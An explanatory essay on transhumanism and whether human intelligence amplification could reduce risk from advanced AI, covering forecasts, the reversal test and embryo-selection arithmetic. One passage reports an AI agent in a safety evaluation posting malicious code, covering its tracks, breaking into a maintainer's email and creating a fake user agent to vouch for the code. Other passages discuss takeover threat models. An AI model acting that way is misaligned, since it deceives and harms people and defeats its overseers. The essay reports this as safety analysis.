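# Transhumanism and human augmentation as a route to safety from advanced AI: the case for and against

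## What is transhumanism, and why does it come up in arguments about AI safety?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives, sharper minds and less suffering, and many expect these changes to eventually produce beings who are no longer human in the ordinary sense. A loose international movement has promoted these ideas since the late 1980s through societies, journals and mailing lists.

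Transhumanism matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, partly because some transhumanists propose to address the danger by making humans more intelligent or connecting human brains to computers. It also matters because several of the writers who first warned that AI might destroy humanity were transhumanists.

### The basic terms

Human augmentation, or enhancement, means using technology to raise a person's capacities above the normal human range, whereas therapy brings a sick or injured person back towards that range. The same technology can do either, depending on who receives it. *What Is Transhumanism?*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, discusses antidepressants, which patients take to recover from depression but "normal" people might take to have far fewer negative emotions. Similarly, a brain implant that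 lets a paralysed patient type is therapy, however advanced its electronics, but it becomes enhancement if it lets someone type faster than healthy hands can.

Intelligence amplification is augmentation meant to raise intelligence. Proposals that bear on AI usually call for the "strong" kind, a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 30 points would bring an average person to a level that about one person in 44 now reaches, and a gain of 50 would bring them to a level that about one in 2,300 reaches.

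A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. A machine could be a posthuman under this definition, so a transhumanist who looks forward to a posthuman future may not much mind whether the posthumans were ever people. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether this matters.

### From Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

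The wish to escape human limits is old. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) finds it in the Epic of Gilgamesh, whose hero searches for a plant that gives immortality. But he places transhumanism's intellectual roots in the Enlightenment, when the Marquis de Condorcet speculated that medicine might keep lengthening human life without any fixed limit.

The biologist Julian Huxley, who was also a prominent eugenicist, gave the idea its usual name in a short essay, *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), although the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used the word in 1940. Huxley thought that even the most fortunate people live far below their capacity. His remedies were mild by later standards. He proposed better education, a more favourable social environment, a systematic study of what human minds can do, and even training in spiritual experience, but not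 implants or altered genes. He wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", yet he ended the essay by predicting an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human known from fossils. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and later transhumanists mostly kept only the prediction.

The technological version of transhumanism developed a generation later. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine*, and in 1990 More redefined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim at a posthuman condition. More's circle, the Extropians, had great confidence in technology and strongly valued individual choice. In 1992 More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list introduced many people to transhumanist ideas.

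In February 1998, Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, announced on that list the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the philosopher David Pearce. In its mission statement, which appears in *Announcement* (Bostrom 1998), the association aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and promised to raise public awareness "of the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies in question. Some of its officers also worried about who would get access to enhancement. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

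### How fear of AI grew up inside the movement

AI became the dominant risk in these discussions, but the argument for taking it seriously is older than the Extropians. The statistician I. J. Good made it in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that it would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Transhumanists never agreed about this, and in 2005 Bostrom described them as divided between those who thought an explosion likely and those who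 expected no sudden change.

Superintelligence, as Bostrom and others defined it, means a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The term has since spread well beyond the mailing lists. Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump argued at the United Nations in September 2026 for renaming frontier AI "super intelligence". Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and distorts policy. That is a reasonable objection to using the name for today's products, but it doesn't weaken Good's argument.

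In 2002 Bostrom published a founding paper on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known figures in AI safety, started out around the turn of the century on SL4, a mailing list for advanced discussion of transhumanism.

Transhumanist hopes for AI and fears about it share a premise, that machines could become powerful enough to transform the human condition within a lifetime. Anyone who looks forward to an immense posthuman future will also count extinction as the loss of that future, on top of the deaths of everyone now alive. But some people accept the premise and still regard the existential risk as low, including Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of research on human-level AI who has led Humanity+. Most people who work on AI safety today probably do not call themselves transhumanists.

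AI safety researchers mostly work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are "two very different things". A common training method has people rate a model's answers and then rewards the model for highly rated answers. Hinton objects that a system can learn to produce answers people like without acquiring the goals they had in mind.

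### Where AI stands in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent that training method at OpenAI, gave the same Toronto audience an example of what can go wrong. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in the year, an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. A human maintainer stood in the way. According to Field, the agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, covered its tracks, broke into the maintainer's email and created another agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code. The incident shows that current systems can deceive people in pursuit of a task, with some planning, although a single test incident cannot show how often this happens.

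AI capabilities have also grown faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own forecasts beat most of the others, but those for the end of 2026 also underestimated progress.

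Forecasts of the next advances in AI give short timelines, but for different events. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away, which would mean 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the demanding test he proposes, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

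Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar for AGI than Hassabis. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an earlier interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2028. He told Fry that "full AGI", which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's description is closer to full AGI, so although the two DeepMind founders sound as if they agree, their forecasts for the same achievement may differ by several years.

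Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run things on Earth as humans do now, so that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate that there is "a high risk" of this within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes that governments will slow it down. In a longer interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the risk of takeover in the coming year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within the year at about one in three if development doesn't slow.

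These are the judgements of well-informed people and aren't based on a formal model. Hassabis runs a company that sells AI, and Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were somewhat too optimistic. Things they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Hassabis's longer-range forecast were off by the same factor, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Even in 2035, a child conceived today would be eight years old.

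Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute this picture on different grounds. They accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, for example, they argue that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster. Two of the three made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species.

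They also doubt that success on tests carries over to everything else. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its results on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers outright. If that gap persists, the self-improvement Good imagined will be slower than the results on checkable tasks suggest.

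Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Christiano about whether the bottlenecks would hold back a hostile system. Hospitals and regulators can slow the spread of a product that needs their consent, but Christiano worries that a system could become too capable to control while it is still inside the company's data centre, before any hospital has been asked to use it. If Christiano is right, the need for augmentation is desperate but there is hardly any time for it, whereas if Kapoor and colleagues are right, there is time to enhance people but less need to do it for safety.

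### Four answers and two goals

People who take the danger from advanced AI seriously have proposed four broad answers. The first is to make humans smarter, by genetic or other biological means. Yudkowsky has supported this because he thinks alignment may be too hard for people as they are. The second is to join humans to machines, through implants or eventually by running minds on computers. Elon Musk has described this as a purpose of the brain-implant company Neuralink. The third is to entrust the future to machines, either as humanity's guardians or as its successors. The view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity is called successionism. The fourth leaves human biology alone and relies on collective action, through regulation, agreed pauses, treaties, and institutions that can withstand shocks.

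Arguments about the first two answers often conflate two goals. One is to keep pace with AI, so that humans can still compete with it for jobs, check its work, or resist it. The other is to become wise enough to align superintelligence before it arrives, or to recognize that nobody should build it yet and act on that.

A one-off enhancement can only delay the point at which people fall behind an AI that keeps improving. Suppose that AI's capability multiplies by *g* every year, and that the enhancement multiplies human capability by *k*. AI then reaches any given lead log *k* / log *g* years later than it otherwise would. If AI's capability doubles every year, doubling human capability delays that lead by one year. These numbers are only an illustration, because intelligence has no natural unit. AI systems can also run around the clock and copy themselves, which no enhanced person can do.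 To keep pace, people would have to go on enhancing themselves indefinitely, and nearly everybody would have to take part.

Alignment would need to be solved only once. If a small group of exceptionally able researchers solved it, everyone else could benefit without understanding the solution, much as people benefit from vaccines they could never have invented. Augmentation would have to make the researchers intelligent enough to solve the problem, and early enough to matter, but they would not have to be as intelligent as the AI. They would also need good judgement, since they could use their extra ability to build dangerous AI sooner.

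An objection that rules out one goal may therefore not apply to the other. For example, AI will always think faster than people, which is a strong reason to doubt that implants could keep anyone competitive. But this has little bearing on Yudkowsky's proposal, which requires enhanced researchers only to finish their work before somebody switches on a superintelligence, not to outthink it.

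## Would smarter people make AI less dangerous?

The "intelligence amplification first" argument is that humanity should make people smarter before trying to build superintelligence. Smarter people might solve the alignment problem, or at least judge more accurately whether anyone had solved it. But they might also be better at building dangerous AI, and some people who have thought hard about the argument are unsure which effect would be larger.

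### How the argument developed

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described intelligence amplification as another way to reach superhuman intelligence. He thought it was probably much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind and engineers could build on the result. Most of his suggestions involved computers rather than biology, such as letting teams of people and programs enter chess tournaments. He had hoped to find approaches that were clearly safer than AI, but was sure only that amplification should be considered and might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified person.

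Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group founded by Yudkowsky, doubted in 2013 that amplification was indispensable. It would be if only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build an aligned AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unaligned one by trial and error, given a few more decades and a lot of computing power. But Muehlhauser guessed that people in the 130 to 170 range could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them to build unaligned AI. If they failed, he thought the reason would probably be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill rather than IQ, and he wasn't confident that those abilities keep improving above an IQ of about 140.

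He also expected amplification to spread widely and speed up science and the economy in general. He leaned, with regret, towards the view that a slower world has a better chance of aligning AI. Safety researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the technology to themselves, but he thought that would be very hard.

The cryptographer Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, would prefer to halt AI development, enhance human intelligence genetically, and have the enhanced people work on AI safety and "metaphilosophy", the study of what philosophical problems are and how anyone solves them. They could then entrust the rest of philosophy to a superintelligence, or decide on something else. Metaphilosophy matters to Dai because a superintelligence might give confident answers to moral questions, and people would need a way to tell whether those answers were right.

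The best-known version of the proposal is in chapter 13 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. An online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, expands on it. They think that alignment is solvable, but that people today are not able enough to reliably tell a real solution from an illusory one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who regularly believed they were close to turning lead into gold. The alchemists' mistakes did limited damage, and chemists eventually learned from them, whereas a mistake with superintelligence could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

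Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They chose Einstein because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could have confirmed it. But high intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose research Muehlhauser cited, has found that people's tendency to favour evidence for their own side has little relation to their measured intelligence. Nobody knows whether this would hold for people far above the present range.

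Several AI companies favour having AI systems do the alignment research. Enhancing human researchers would also pass the problem to something smarter than today's humans, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans come "pre-aligned", because enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. They accept that enhanced people might grab power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

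Because enhanced researchers would need years or decades, Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect them to outpace AI development, and want governments to shut down frontier work first. Their appeal to biotechnologists, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that smarter people might help even without solving alignment. They might design better treaties and professional rules, or advance medicine so quickly that there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

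### The reversal test

All of these writers assume that greater intelligence would, or at least could, be good for the world overall. Many people doubt this, for reasons ranging from inequality to better weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that much of this opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, and proposed a test for it.

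They first reviewed evidence that the bias is common. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had much more reliable service than the others, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among the customers with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep what they had and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

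The reversal test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. If someone objects that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. Most people say that this would be bad too, which implies that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Only a few levels of intelligence are likely to be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity happened to be at one. The objectors therefore need to explain why it is. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that status quo bias has probably influenced them.

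It is sometimes reasonable to oppose both an increase and a decrease, as with height. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. The test also does not apply to objectors who would welcome a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, thinks that parents should not have genetic control over their children, and he seems to believe that they already control them too much.

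Bostrom and Ord considered four explanations that an opponent of higher intelligence might give:

- Evolution may have already found the best level. They reply that evolution favours reproduction rather than well-being, and that conditions have changed. Food is plentiful enough to feed a larger brain, caesarean sections make a larger head less dangerous at birth, and modern life rewards abstract reasoning far more than life on the savanna did.
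- The change itself may be costly, since schools, for example, would need new curricula. They reply that society would pay these costs once and enjoy the benefits permanently.
- Nobody can foresee the consequences. They reply that unexpected consequences may be good as well as bad. Our ape-like ancestors could not have foreseen literature or medicine when they were deciding (hypothetically) whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. Greater intelligence could also reduce existing risks such as pandemics.
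- Perhaps people have moral reasons only to benefit those who will exist anyway, and no reason to create smarter people. They reply that those who already exist would gain from a more capable younger generation, which could look after them in old age and cure more diseases.

Bostrom and Ord then combined these considerations in a thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and doctors offer a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Almost everyone would accept it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become smarter than they were originally unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Letting the poison disappear has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord argue that doing that would have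 been good too.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord, who proposed the test, overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord themselves note in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on a large change than on a small one, because it is less of a coincidence for an optimum to lie somewhere within a wide range. That limit applies here because strong amplification would be a large change.

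### Does the test work for AI risk?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), applied the test to AI in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). He argues that making people less smart would not decrease existential risk, and that it is not very plausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one for avoiding such risk. He concludes that making people smarter would probably decrease it. He calls this a "proof" but admits that it isn't really one.

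The claim that lower intelligence would not reduce the risk is doubtful for AI. Bostrom and Ord were asking about consequences overall, and almost nobody thinks the world would be better overall if people were less intelligent. But AI is dangerous only because people are clever enough to build it, and a much less able population would take longer to do so or never manage it. Someone thinking only about AI could therefore argue that the risk rises with intelligence, without claiming that the present level is special. Muehlhauser's preference for a slower world fits this argument. He could hold it without favouring poisoning the water supply to make people less intelligent, because lower intelligence would be terrible in many other ways.

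Benson-Tilsen replies that if greater ability reliably makes things worse, something is deeply wrong with society, and people who believe this should be working to fix it. Most of them aren't, so he suspects that the objection is somewhat insincere. But someone can believe that society uses intelligence well in general and badly in AI. Companies collect the profits from AI while everyone bears the risk, which would lead clever people to build it too quickly even in a healthy society. Governments usually deal with this kind of problem, such as pollution, through regulation rather than by relying on people to become wiser.

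The risk may also rise with intelligence up to some level and then fall. A gain of 10 points might mostly produce more people who can build AI, while a gain of 50 might produce some who can align it. The test can't show where humanity is on such a curve, and the effect on risk would depend heavily on the size of the gain and who receives it.

Benson-Tilsen himself raised another objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), which collects every reason he could think of that amplification might increase the risk. Laws, customs and professions have had a long time to adapt to people as they are now. Whatever ability society has to restrain dangerous technologies is part of that adaptation, and a rapid change in human abilities could disrupt it. The present level of intelligence may therefore be better than one chosen at random.

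This objection resembles the argument from transition costs, which Bostrom and Ord answered by saying that society bears such costs only once. Their answer is much weaker if the transition could cause extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy the permanent benefits. But the objection depends on rapid change. Children with enhanced genes would reach adulthood over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust, whereas a drug that made adults much smarter within a year would not. AI is also already changing the conditions to which institutions have adapted, so leaving human intelligence alone would not preserve those conditions.

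The reversal test therefore supports amplification less strongly in the case of AI than in general. It is a good reply to people who simply feel that the present level of intelligence must be about right, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks clever people are the source of the danger. Supporters of amplification need separate reasons to expect the extra intelligence to do more good than harm.

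### Do good outcomes need more intelligence than bad ones?

Benson-Tilsen's main reason is that good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable power from it. Similarly, he thinks building an AI that causes havoc takes much less understanding than building one that benefits humanity. If bad outcomes are already achievable and good ones still require new ideas, additional intelligence should help more with the good ones.

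Intelligence makes the most difference on problems that allow only one attempt. People usually learn by trial and error. Someone building AGI without concern for safety can work this way, because each failed attempt leaves everyone alive and teaches the builder something. But if Benson-Tilsen is right that an unsafe first superintelligence would kill everyone, people trying to make it safe have to get it right through theory and foresight, which depend heavily on intelligence.

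This reasoning seems sound, but it assumes that people of present intelligence can already build dangerous AI. If they can, smarter people would affect when someone builds it more than whether anyone does, and they could greatly improve the chance of doing it safely. If today's researchers would never have succeeded, smarter ones might create a danger that otherwise would not have existed. The forecasts that AGI is only a few years away support Benson-Tilsen's assumption, but they also leave very little time for his remedy.

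Benson-Tilsen also argues that millions of additional geniuses could cure diseases and make society richer, so people would have less reason to gamble on AGI. If amplification were widely available, he adds, the majority who oppose building AGI would become better at restraining the minority who want to build it. Finally, he argues that smarter leaders of AI laboratories would see sooner that they were building something that could kill them. He compares them to a person who understands viruses and so recoils from a needle just used on someone with HIV, even though the virus is invisible.

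The argument about laboratory leaders is the least convincing of these. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Evidently they can recognise the danger and still think it better to build the technology than to leave it to a rival. The argument from abundance has a similar weakness. Better medicine would remove one reason to build AGI, but it would not remove the military and commercial advantages of having it. Because of those advantages, Vinge thought that laws against superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

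### Which research would speed up most?

Even if amplification helped with alignment, it could do harm by helping the builders of AI more. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen divides AI capabilities research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research takes ideas that have already shown promise and scales them up enormously, with big training runs, high salaries and a lot of public attention. Blue research is driven by ideas, and people can do it with ordinary computers and long conversations. Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but Blue research probably does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

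Amplification would directly speed up Blue research, which depends most on difficult ideas, more than Red research, which also needs chips, electricity and money. Unfortunately, Blue research is also harder to regulate. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply, but would struggle even to define a dangerous theoretical idea. Benson-Tilsen adds that smart people may find technical puzzles on computers especially attractive, and that Red research could still gain indirectly because it has the money to recruit them. Laboratories might also hurry if they feared that a generation of smarter people would soon replace them or shut them down.

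Regulation would probably benefit less. The people who want to restrain AI already know most of what they need to say, but they need time to explain it, and politicians need time to understand the danger and negotiate with one another. Most of the politicians and voters involved are already alive and would get little or no amplification. Benson-Tilsen worries that if researchers speed up and regulators don't, AI research could pass the point where regulators can control it, much as governments have never managed to stop film piracy.

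He also gives several reasons why alignment might gain less than capabilities from smarter researchers. Capabilities researchers can experiment on existing systems, but many of the hardest alignment problems may appear only in an AGI. One new training method can improve many systems at once, whereas a discovery in alignment often just rules out an approach that had seemed promising. Many fairly smart people can work on capabilities in parallel. In alignment, each person first has to understand why earlier approaches failed, so a few exceptional people may be worth more than many good ones. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and caution, which an increase in IQ might not bring.

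Suppose that, from the day the amplified researchers start work, solving alignment would take *A* years at the present pace and building AGI would take *C* years, with *A* greater than *C*. If amplification speeds up both by a factor of *s*, they take *A*/*s* and *C*/*s* years. AGI still arrives before alignment is solved, and sooner than it would have without amplification. In an open race, then, amplification that helps both sides equally doesn't save anyone, as Benson-Tilsen also concludes.

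A pause changes this result. If governments stop capabilities research for *P* years while alignment research continues, alignment finishes first if *P* is more than (*A* − *C*)/*s*. Suppose that, without amplification, alignment would take 40 years and AGI 10. The pause then has to last more than 30 years, or more than 15 if amplification doubles the speed of both kinds of research. An equal speed-up therefore helps a great deal, but only if there is a pause, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to insist on shutting down the AI companies first.

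The benefit disappears if the speed-up is unequal enough. If amplification made capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research only 1.2 times as fast, the necessary pause would grow slightly, to about 31 years. A pause might stop only Red research, since that is what inspectors can see. Amplified people could then continue Blue research during the pause, and the world would have less than *C*/*s* years left when it ended.

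Nobody has measured any of these speeds. Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe many of the arguments on his own list, at least as he states them there, although some give him "real pause". In a later post, *New cause area* (March 2026), he still thought amplification was likely to be quite helpful. He guessed that getting it in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, even if AGI has an even chance of arriving within 15 years. That would be a very large benefit for a research programme, but a one-point reduction is small enough that a modest error about which research speeds up most could turn it into an increase.

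### The very intelligent people who already exist

Wei Dai, who supports amplification, raised a different difficulty in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If IQ averages 100 worldwide, about one person in 740, or 11 million people, should have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about existential risk from AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of it, but Dai doesn't think this is still a good excuse. He concludes that "strategic competence", the ability to notice what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplification would not supply what humanity most lacks, and it could create harder strategic problems.

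Benson-Tilsen objected that 11 million was too high, because the usual IQ scale comes from rich and healthy countries. Dai then tried other assumptions and got figures from about 1 million to 7.5 million. International data on IQ are poor, so none of these numbers is reliable, but Dai's argument doesn't depend on them. Even a million very intelligent people would be far more than the number who work on AI risk.

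Much then depends on how strategically competent people would be after large-scale amplification. Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that strategic competence, like wisdom, deep empathy and the ability to organise large groups, requires high intelligence but also other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence helps a lot if someone has those other traits. Someone without them can compensate by being extremely smart and working very hard, but this is inefficient. Benson-Tilsen concluded that amplification would still be valuable, and that it would also be worth finding out how parents, schools and culture could encourage the other traits.

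Dai's observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 2,000 people worked full-time on AI risk and all had IQs above 145. They would still be only about one in 5,500 of the 11 million, or "almost none", even though intelligence would have been essential to their work. The observation does show that high intelligence seldom leads people to work on the problem. If amplification doubled the number of very intelligent people and the new ones chose careers as such people do now, it would add another 2,000 safety researchers and far more people doing other things, including building AI.

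The objection therefore applies mainly to amplification for everyone. Benson-Tilsen assumes this approach because he thinks restricting access would be unfair and probably impossible. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to choose altruistic people and have them work on the problem, but selecting a small group raises separate questions about power.

### Would people need to become more moral as well?

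Greater intelligence could also increase the harm people do on purpose or through indifference. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, the direct physical consequences might not be too bad, but without it they would be disastrous.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this argument in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Like Benson-Tilsen, they start from the fact that harming is easier than helping, but they draw the opposite conclusion. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups become able to cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered disease. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, so more people would have this power, and only a few would need to misuse it. Persson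 and Savulescu also think that human morality evolved for life in small groups, so people care about their families and the near future but find it hard to care about strangers or distant generations.

The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people have the means to cause one. If one person in a million would cause a catastrophe given the means, and 100,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 10 per cent. If 10 million people have the means, it is almost certain. Moral enhancement would have to make such people a hundred times rarer to cancel out that hundredfold increase. A voluntary treatment could hardly do that, because the most dangerous people would be the least likely to take it. Persson and Savulescu recognised this and suggested that a safe moral enhancement, if anyone developed one, should probably be compulsory, as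 education is.

They thought the danger was a reason against cognitive enhancement, but they admitted that there were also reasons in favour and did not decide which were stronger. They firmly concluded that research on cognitive enhancement should go together with research on moral enhancement, which they expected to take a long time.

The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that a treatment which made wrongdoing impossible would also destroy the freedom that gives doing right its value. He also doubted that anyone could improve morality by strengthening particular emotions, because the same emotion can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A person who feels no strong aversion to anyone may fail to oppose people who should be opposed. He argued that prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which people correct by reasoning and learning. Harris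 concluded that the reliable methods of moral enhancement are upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement, so making people smarter is already a way of making them morally better.

The appeal to freedom is hard to accept when the alternative might be a catastrophe. Societies already limit the freedom to do serious harm, and few people think that locking up dangerous pathogens makes scientists less virtuous. Harris's claim about intelligence is more important, and there is some evidence for it. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had groups play games in which each player could gain by betraying a partner, but both did better over time if they cooperated. Groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate much more. But the difference appeared when cooperation paid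 off in the long run, so the experiment shows that intelligent people are better at seeing where their own interests lie, not that they care more about others. AI companies racing each other might need to care more about others if each expects to gain from the race while the rest of the world bears most of the risk.

The evidence that drugs can make people more moral is poor. *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld et al., 2005), which became a favourite example in the debate, found that people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin entrusted more money to strangers in an investment game. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck et al., 2020) repeated the experiment with a much larger group and found no overall effect. *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (De Dreu et al., 2011) reported that the hormone made people favour their own group. If that is right, oxytocin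 would strengthen the narrow loyalty that Persson and Savulescu want to overcome.

Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) had more success with citalopram, a common antidepressant. People who took a single dose became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. But philosophers disagree about whether this is an improvement, since refusing to harm one person may mean letting the others die. Researchers testing a moral enhancement would first have to decide what counts as success.

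One reader of *New cause area* suggested offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement. No moral enhancement exists yet, and genetic methods may not provide one soon. As Benson-Tilsen points out, it is hard to increase a trait that researchers cannot measure well, and IQ is far easier to measure than wisdom or kindness. Biological amplification is therefore likely to raise IQ first, even if humanity needs another trait more.

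## How much could biology raise human intelligence, and how soon?

Couples who use IVF in the United States can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ. The likely gain is a few points, far short of the 30 to 50 points or more that "strong" amplification requires. Scientists have proposed methods for much larger gains but have not made any of these methods work in people. Most of them also start with an embryo, so the resulting person would need about twenty years to become a researcher.

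### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much better or worse people with each variant tend to do. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for all the variants in one genome.

Researchers rate a score by the share of a trait's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that it explains. The square root of that share is the score's correlation with the trait, so a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ. Such a score is a weak guide to any one person. Someone who guessed that every stranger had an IQ of 100 would typically be wrong by 15 points, and knowing each stranger's score would reduce the typical error to 14.

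The scores have improved, though. In 2019 the best ones for intelligence explained about 5 per cent of the variance. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (2025), Lin, Procopio and colleagues put the figure at up to 11 per cent among unrelated people. King's College London, where the team did the work, reports up to 18 per cent for cognitive and educational outcomes taken together.

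### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. With embryo selection, a laboratory also reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score. The expected gain in IQ, compared with choosing at random, is

gain = *m*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

where *R*² is the share of variance that the score explains, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *m*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. This is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The formula divides *R*² by two because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. The variance of the score among siblings is half its variance in the population.

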